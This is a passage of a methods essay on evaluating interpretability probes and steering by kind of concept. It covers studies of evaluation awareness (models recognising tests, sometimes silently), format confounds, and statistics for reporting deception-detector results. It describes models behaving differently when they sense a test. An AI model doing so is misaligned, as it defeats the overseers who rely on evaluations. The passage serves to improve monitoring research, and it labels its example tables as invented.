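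These results may underestimate probes, because the training that taught the model to use the sign could also have changed how it represents evaluations. Adding the first direction at six layers raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%. So it can push the model towards treating a prompt as a test, although it barely predicts which prompts the model treats that way without this steering.

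*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six other models. A probe built from stated contexts separated WildChat requests from items in MASK, the honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Within MASK, where every prompt comes from the same source, the probe's scores correlated at less than 0.19 with how clearly the model mentioned a test. For four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. However, the models showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their answers, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

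### Is evaluation awareness one capability?

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared several measures in 37 open models. They separate three components:

- an internal signal that a probe can read;
- the ability to identify a test when asked, which largely follows the format;
- how easily a rewritten prompt changes the model's answer to that question.

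Of the 37 models asked to classify chat transcripts, 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four cells, the best model reached 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it called nearly everything in test format an evaluation. Part of this drop must come from the labels, since a model can't be expected to recognise the first line of a dialogue as a test.

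Nayan and colleagues calculated the correlations between six measures, and only one of the 15 was significant. Models that were better at identifying tests changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently, for example as a hypothetical (ρ = −0.79). The ability to identify tests in transcripts had almost no correlation with probe scores (−0.11) or with results on the four cells (−0.18).

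The missing correlations don't prove that the components are separate, because two measures of one capability will also correlate weakly if either is unreliable, and Noël's results suggest that probe scores are. Nayan and colleagues also change their list of components in their conclusion, replacing the third with sensitivity to the framing of harmful requests, the one measure that does correlate with identifying tests. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of how a model will behave.

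### Rewrites that leave the difference in place

Nayan and colleagues think that the internal signal survives changes of format. Their main evidence is a logistic-regression probe for Gemma-2-9B, trained on original SAD prompts and tested on rewritten versions of held-out ones:

| SAD prompts | Model's own accuracy | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| With a request for reasoning and an answer in JSON | 0.510 | 0.983 |
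| With a statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| With that statement and a warning about retraining | 0.338 | 0.991 |

The rewrites confuse the model but hardly affect the probe. But each rewrite adds the same text to testing and deployment prompts. The testing prompts are still multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are still users' requests, so a probe that had learned only this difference would also withstand the rewrites. The experiment shows that the probe still works when text is added, but the rewrites don't change the format, which Devbunova found to be decisive.

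In a more informative experiment, they trained difference-in-means probes on direct questions about evaluation, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, and tested them in ten Gemma models. At the best layer, the average AUROC was 0.73 on SAD and 0.70 on Devbunova's four cells. If the probes had read only format, the 0.70 should have been much closer to 0.5. But the average over all layers on the four cells was 0.51, so much of the 0.70 may come from picking the best layer on the test data. The datasets' topics also remain a possible cue.

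They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along such a direction at three layers. Steering towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed 7.5 percentage points more often, while a random direction had no such effect. This suggests that the direction affects more than the recognition of multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show that the near-perfect probe in the table uses the same information.

### Why crossing matters when methods are compared

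An evaluation that leaves format and situation tied together can reward a method for the wrong ability. Suppose a detector recognises test format perfectly and knows nothing else. If all evaluation items have that format and all deployment prompts are casual, its AUROC is 1. Adding a few exceptions barely helps. If 10% of the prompts on each side have the other side's format, the detector ranks 81% of pairs correctly and ties on another 18%, so its AUROC is

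0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90.

Only when both formats are equally common on both sides does the score fall to 0.5.

The difference in format can also change which method seems better. On the SAD prompts in the table above, Nayan and colleagues report that a difference-in-means probe stayed near chance, while logistic regression scored at least 0.98. Logistic regression can get that score by telling multiple-choice questions from users' requests, so the result may belong with surface concepts, even though "evaluation awareness" names an abstract, safety-relevant one. Averaging it with results for deception or intent would make trained probes look better at detecting abstract concepts than anyone has shown them to be.

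A bag-of-words classifier is an easy first check here, as it was for AxBench, but a low score would not rule out surface cues, because word order and layout can also reveal the label. Crossed controls test a suspected cue directly, but they work only for cues a researcher thinks of. Devbunova, for example, crossed format with origin, but the dataset was still confounded with the label.

To remove that cue as well, a researcher needs the same kind of task in real use and in a test. The UK AI Security Institute is trying this for coding agents. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it collected tasks from its staff's everyday use of Claude Code, which lets it distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. So far it has used these data to study what models say about being in a test. The same data could show whether a probe still separates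 evaluation from deployment when the tasks no longer differ.

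## What would a report broken down by kind of concept contain?

A report broken down by kind of concept would describe how the evaluators sorted the concepts into kinds, list every method's score on every concept, and give the gap between methods separately for each kind. It would also include a test of whether that gap differs between kinds by more than chance would explain. The statistics are standard in other fields, but most interpretability benchmarks have too few concepts for them.

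### Breakdowns in medicine and machine learning

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes publishing machine learning models with a document, called a model card, that gives the model's performance for separate groups and for combinations of them, such as gender and age together. It cites as a precedent a US Food and Drug Administration rule that in 1998 began to require clinical trial results broken down by categories such as age, race and gender. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal included two worked examples, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector.

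Breaking results down can reveal large differences. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper also describes an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found.

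Sometimes nobody has labelled the groups that matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that performance can differ by up to 20% between subsets of cases that share one diagnostic label. It describes three ways to find such subsets: adding finer labels, examining the errors, and using an algorithm to search for groups. A label such as "deception" can hide similar differences. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) pointed out that the failures of medical models don't always correspond to the information developers have about their cases. Groups chosen in advance will therefore miss some failures, which is one reason to publish results in enough detail for others to regroup them.

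Few researchers report their results in full. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues did. They ask researchers to publish the result on every test item, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be required. For detection, a report would include each method's score for each text, because readers can't calculate the AUROC for a new subset of texts from the AUROC for all of them. For steering, it would include the steered responses and the judge's separate ratings.

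Publishing the full table takes little extra work once the experiment has been run. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of combining a text's token activations into one vector and reports the results for all 17 concepts in each of three models. The whole experiment took about 44 hours of GPU time, including only about four for detection scoring.

The full table also lets readers check which concepts an analysis excludes. Agarwal's significance test leaves out concepts on which a small neural network clearly beat a linear probe. This removes toxicity and deference, two of the concepts most relevant to safety, although both still count towards the mean.

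### Sorting concepts before seeing the scores

A concept's name is a poor guide to what kind of concept it is. Agarwal puts planning in a "semantic-abstract" family with narrative and deference, and planning was the easiest of the 17 concepts, with a mean AUROC of 0.96. But the negative examples for planning exclude passages with planning keywords, so particular words help predict the label.

The five hardest concepts are causation, hedging, contrast, legal formality and negation. Agarwal made the negatives for all five by rewriting the positive passages without the telltale words, but did not do this for any of the six easiest concepts, so the order of difficulty may reflect how the examples were made. At least four of the five have a mean AUROC between 0.39 and 0.41. If the activations lacked the necessary information, as Agarwal concludes, the AUROC would be about 0.5. In Henry's comparison,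 a linear probe detected causation almost perfectly. The scores may be below 0.5 because the training data contained one passage of a pair and the test data the other, so a probe that recognised the passage would give it the wrong label.

Expert judgement can mislead too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed a set of science questions and found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

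Evaluators can instead measure four properties of every concept before they run the methods:

- **Word cues.** A bag-of-words classifier, like the one in AxBench, shows how well word counts alone predict the labels.
- **Need for context.** People label some of the texts twice, first on their own and then with the surrounding conversation. If context greatly improves their labels, the concept depends on it.
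- **Human ratings.** At least two people judge independently whether particular words identify the concept, and the report gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa.
- **Agreement between example pairs.** This is the average cosine similarity between the activation differences of separate pairs.

The table shows what the results might look like. Its last column gives each concept's stratum, the group of similar concepts with which the report would list its results. All the numbers are invented.

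| Concept | Bag of words (AUROC) | Labels people get right: text alone / with context | Raters' kappa | Agreement between pairs | Stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains emojis | 0.99 | 99% / 99% | 0.95 | 0.70 | surface |
| is sarcastic | 0.61 | 84% / 88% | 0.70 | 0.38 | abstract, text is enough |
| defers to the user | 0.58 | 55% / 86% | 0.72 | 0.24 | abstract, needs context |
| falsely denies knowledge | 0.92 | 52% / 90% | 0.75 | 0.30 | none yet |

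The last row shows why evaluators can't assign a concept to a stratum from its bag-of-words score alone. In this dataset, as with denied knowledge in Liars' Bench, the wording separates most lies from honest replies, even though nobody can tell that a denial is false from its words alone. The evaluators should add honest denials, or lies that don't deny anything, before they assign this concept to a stratum.

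A report should give the agreement between pairs for each concept and use it in a second analysis, rather than group concepts by it. Agreement depends on the model, and it also predicts how well difference in means will do, so grouping by it would almost guarantee that difference in means looks worse in one group than in another.

The strata are still subjective to the extent that somebody has to choose the cut-offs. One evaluator might count a concept as surface if its bag-of-words score is at least 0.85 and as abstract if it is at most 0.65, while another might use 0.80 and 0.70. Evaluators can address this by publishing the cut-offs in advance, listing borderline concepts separately, and repeating the analysis with other cut-offs. Agarwal did something similar by saving the exclusion rule and the smallest difference of interest to a file before the main comparison. Evaluators should also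 tell readers if a small shift in the cut-offs changes the conclusion.

### Seven cats and 56 meals

Most error margins in this field describe uncertainty about texts, while the claims are about concepts. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a cat food example. A manufacturer tests two recipes for 28 days, one in the morning and one in the evening. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of the first recipe and 107.2 grams of the second. Only seven cats took part, and some may simply prefer the second recipe, so the result is less promising than the 56 meals make it look. Feeding the same seven cats for another year would measure their tastes very precisely but provide little information about other cats.

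When interpretability methods are compared, adding texts makes the score for a concept such as "baseball" more precise, but it doesn't show how the methods would perform on concepts that nobody tested.

Since 1973, when Clark published "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", psychologists have argued about whether results from a sample of words apply to all words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains his argument with two experimenters. One tests whether people do better on nouns than on verbs, and the other tests the opposite, using a different set of words. Both want to draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs, but they have tested only the words they picked. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that there are too many possible words and sentences to test them all. There are also too many possible concepts to test them all.

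Ignoring this variation can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulated experiments that tests ignoring one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

A recent example comes from GSM-Symbolic, a language-model benchmark with 50 variants of each of 100 school maths questions. Its developers reported that 25 models did worse on the variants than on the original questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and treated the data as 100 questions instead of 5,000. Individually, only eight models showed a significant change. This doesn't prove that the other twelve are unaffected, but the original data were weaker evidence than they seemed.

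Agarwal's benchmark has the same weakness. Its planned margin of error for a mean over 17 concepts is ±0.0097, based on the number of passages, but scores for individual concepts range from 0.39 to 0.96. If the 17 are a sample of all the concepts someone might use these methods on, the margin for the mean is closer to ±0.12. The margin for the difference between two methods is smaller, because a hard concept usually lowers both scores, so most of this variation cancels out.

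Whether the concepts count as a sample depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in the population. Likewise, someone who only wants to detect insider trading needs to know the error over texts about insider trading. Someone who claims that a method is better for abstract concepts also needs the error over concepts, and should say which population the concepts come from. For AxBench, that population is the list of SAE feature descriptions on Neuronpedia.

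### Method, stratum and concept in one model

A mixed model combines effects that would stay the same if somebody repeated the study with new concepts (fixed effects) with effects that would change (random effects). For the score *y* of method *m* on concept *c* in stratum *s*, it could be

*y*(*m*, *c*) = μ + *a*(*m*) + *b*(*s*) + *g*(*m*, *s*) + *u*(*c*) + *v*(*m*, *c*) + error

The terms have the following meanings:

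- μ is the overall average.
- *a*(*m*) is how much better or worse the method is overall.
- *b*(*s*) is how easy the stratum is.
- *g*(*m*, *s*) is the interaction between method and stratum, which shows whether the method does unusually well or badly on this kind of concept.
- *u*(*c*) is how easy this concept is compared with others in its stratum.
- *v*(*m*, *c*) is how well the method suits this particular concept.
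- The error covers chance variation from the choice of texts or the training run.

The last three terms are random. In the cat experiment, *u* would describe how much a cat eats in general, and *v* would describe which recipe it prefers.

Evaluators can easily forget *v*. This does no harm when there is one score for each method and concept, because *v* becomes part of the error. But if they test every concept in six models or with several training runs, a formula without *v* counts each run as new evidence about the methods. Henry's 102 combinations of model and concept, for example, contain only 17 concepts. Barr and colleagues found that leaving out this kind of term can lead to "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

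Related concepts can reduce the effective sample size further. For example, the 16 specialised deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues fell into four groups. Suppose each group covers four types of deception, and the gap between two methods has a correlation of 0.8 between types in the same group. The 16 types then provide only as much information as about 4.7 unrelated concepts (16 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)). The formula needs another random term for such groups.

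With only two methods, an analyst can answer the main question more simply by subtracting one method's score from the other's for each concept and averaging these paired differences within each stratum. To get an interval, the analyst draws concepts at random with replacement, recalculates the average, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Długosz and colleagues resampled whole questions this way, keeping all the variants of a question together. To test the interaction, the analyst shuffles the stratum labels among the concepts many times and counts how often the difference between the strata is at least as large as the real one.

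The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction between method and kind of concept. Suppose method A has an AUROC of 0.98 and method B 0.96 on surface concepts, while A has 0.80 and B 0.60 on abstract ones. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20. But A ranks half as many pairs of texts wrongly as B does on both kinds of concept, so there is no interaction in the ratio of errors. Evaluators should choose the scale in advance. For a monitor that flags deceptive replies, the share it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms may be more useful than AUROC.

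### Estimates that borrow from other concepts

Mixed models also help with concepts that have few examples. Taking each concept's score at face value exaggerates accidents, while using only the stratum's average ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between them:

estimate = *w* × the concept's own gap + (1 − *w*) × the stratum's average gap

The weight is *w* = τ² / (τ² + *e*²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across concepts and *e* is the standard error of this concept's measured gap.

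Suppose the average gap in a stratum is 0.04 and τ is 0.06. A new concept has a gap of 0.20, but with few examples its standard error is 0.08. The weight on its own gap is then 0.36, and the estimate is about 0.10. With many more examples and a standard error of 0.02, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate about 0.18. A surprising result therefore moves further towards the average when it is based on less data.

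Partial pooling can be a disadvantage for safety-relevant concepts. If a method really fails on threat severity, for example, and the dataset is small, partial pooling will make that failure look milder. The report should therefore print the raw gap beside the pooled one. The UK AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for this kind of analysis, designed for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions within subject areas.

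### How many concepts does a stratum need?

The answer depends on the size of the gap and on how much the paired differences vary between concepts. The usual approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. With a standard deviation (SD) of 0.10 and a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 4, or about 31 concepts. Showing that the gap differs by 0.05 between two strata takes twice as many concepts in each stratum, about 63, because both gaps are uncertain. A more exact calculation gives 34 and 64.

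The table shows what smaller samples can detect with an 80% chance, assuming the same SD. The first row is too optimistic because the approximation works poorly for tiny samples.

| Concepts per stratum | Smallest detectable gap | Smallest detectable difference between two strata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 63 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

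Several recent studies use between 10 and 17 concepts. Henry's 17 concepts belong to seven types, and Agarwal's 17 belong to five families of three or four. If the standard deviation is near 0.10, these studies can detect moderate gaps across all their concepts, but only very large ones within a single type or family.

*Retrieval is Enough* uses ten concepts to compare HARP, an agent that searches a database of activations, with an activation oracle, a language model finetuned to answer questions about activations. HARP's mean AUROC is higher by 0.015 on all the negatives (0.892 to 0.877) and by 0.100 on the hard negatives alone (0.856 to 0.756). Ten concepts are far too few to establish that the 0.015 lead holds for concepts in general. The 0.100 lead is large enough to detect in principle, but each concept has so few hard negatives that the lead's SD across concepts is probably well above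 0.10.

Agarwal's best method beats the common practice of using the last token by 0.016 on average. Even if the standard deviation of that gap across concepts were only 0.05, it would take about 77 concepts to show that the gap holds for concepts in general. The mean also doesn't show which concepts the lead comes from. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method leads by 0.042–0.113 in every model. But its overall lead in Llama is only 0.003, so it must trail there by an average of at least about 0.018 on the other eleven concepts.

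The SD of 0.10 is a guess that evaluators should replace with a figure from a pilot study. Henry's published averages imply that the gap between the linear probe and difference in means has an SD of at least 0.05 across combinations of model and concept. Comparing steering methods takes more concepts. On 500 AxBench concepts, LoRA led a lightweight adapter by 0.047, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.072. If this is a 95% interval over concepts, the SD is about 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 2, and detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 270 concepts. AxBench has enough concepts overall, but a stratum with 8% of them has only 40.

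### A filled-in template

The results table needs one row per stratum, with the full table of concepts in an appendix. The numbers below are all invented and describe two detection methods, A and B, on 64 concepts per stratum. The crossed data are extra test sets in which a suspected cue, such as test format, no longer predicts the label.

| Stratum | A | B | Gap, A − B (95% interval) | B scores higher on | Gap on crossed data |
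|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 (0.015 to 0.045) | 20 of 64 | – |
| Abstract, text is enough | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 (−0.015 to 0.035) | 29 of 64 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Abstract, needs context | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) | 44 of 64 | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.08) |
| **All** | **0.863** | **0.870** | **−0.007 (−0.020 to 0.007)** | **93 of 192** | |

Below the table, the report would give the interaction effect, a gap 0.09 larger for surface concepts than for concepts that need context (interval 0.06 to 0.12). It would also state the rules for assigning concepts to strata, how the evaluators chose the layer and combined tokens, any exclusions, and the number of texts per concept.

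A and B nearly tie in the last line, but A leads on surface concepts and B leads on concepts that need context. B's lead doubles on the crossed data, so some of A's ordinary score probably comes from the suspected cues. But B still loses on 20 of these 64 concepts. The report should therefore also give each safety-relevant concept its own row, with intervals over texts, because people deploy detectors for specific concepts.

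### Chance findings and the headline number

Each additional stratum raises the chance of a false finding. If two methods are equally good in every stratum, the chance of at least one significant gap at the 5% level is 14% with three strata and 40% with ten. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the features for a breakdown in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

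Długosz and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which also works for strata. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, and so on until one fails. For three strata with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first gap is significant. Researchers can still explore other groupings in the published data, but they need new concepts to confirm what they find.

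A significant gap in only one of two strata doesn't show that their gaps differ, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose each stratum has 31 concepts and an SD of 0.10, and the gaps are 0.05 (interval 0.015 to 0.085) and 0.03 (−0.005 to 0.065). Only the first gap is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.02, with a margin of 0.05 either way, which is too small to be significant. The template therefore includes a separate test of the interaction.

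A stronger objection is that readers want one number. Burnell and colleagues accept that a single number makes comparison easy, but point out that a simple average treats every task as equally important, whether it is about sports or causal reasoning. Publishing the weights with the number answers this objection. Someone who searches text for topics might give surface concepts a weight of 80% and the other strata 10% each, which puts A ahead by 0.019 in the template. Someone who monitors a model for dishonesty might give 80% to concepts that need context, which puts B ahead by 0.044. Both are legitimate headline numbers because readers can see what they measure.

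### Paying for abstract concepts

Good data for abstract concepts take a lot of work to produce, so evaluators tend to use what already exists. Agarwal wanted examples of every concept from at least three domains but made an exception for deference, because the only sizeable English collection available consisted of texts labelled by politeness. A model can politely disagree with a user, so a detector trained on these texts may not recognise deference to a false claim.

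Evaluators can save money by testing more concepts with fewer examples each. Suppose the true gap between two methods varies between concepts with an SD of 0.08, and measuring it with 100 texts per concept adds noise with an SD of 0.06. The measured gap then has an SD of 0.10 across concepts. The table shows how many concepts and texts it would take to detect an average gap of 0.05, assuming the noise falls with the square root of the number of texts per concept.

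| Texts per concept | Concepts needed | Texts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65 | about 1,600 |
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 400 | 23 | 9,200 |

Even with unlimited texts, the evaluators would need 20 concepts. Small datasets save less effort than they appear to in the table, because each new concept also needs a definition, raters and crossed controls. Small datasets also can't be used to measure how a detector performs at a low rate of false alarms, so the few concepts that matter most for safety still need large datasets.

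Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of a detailed analysis against the consequences of a failure. By that standard, a deception detector justifies more spending on data than a baseball detector. Evaluators who can test only five abstract concepts can still report each one in its own row with an interval, as long as they don't present the average as a result about abstract concepts in general.
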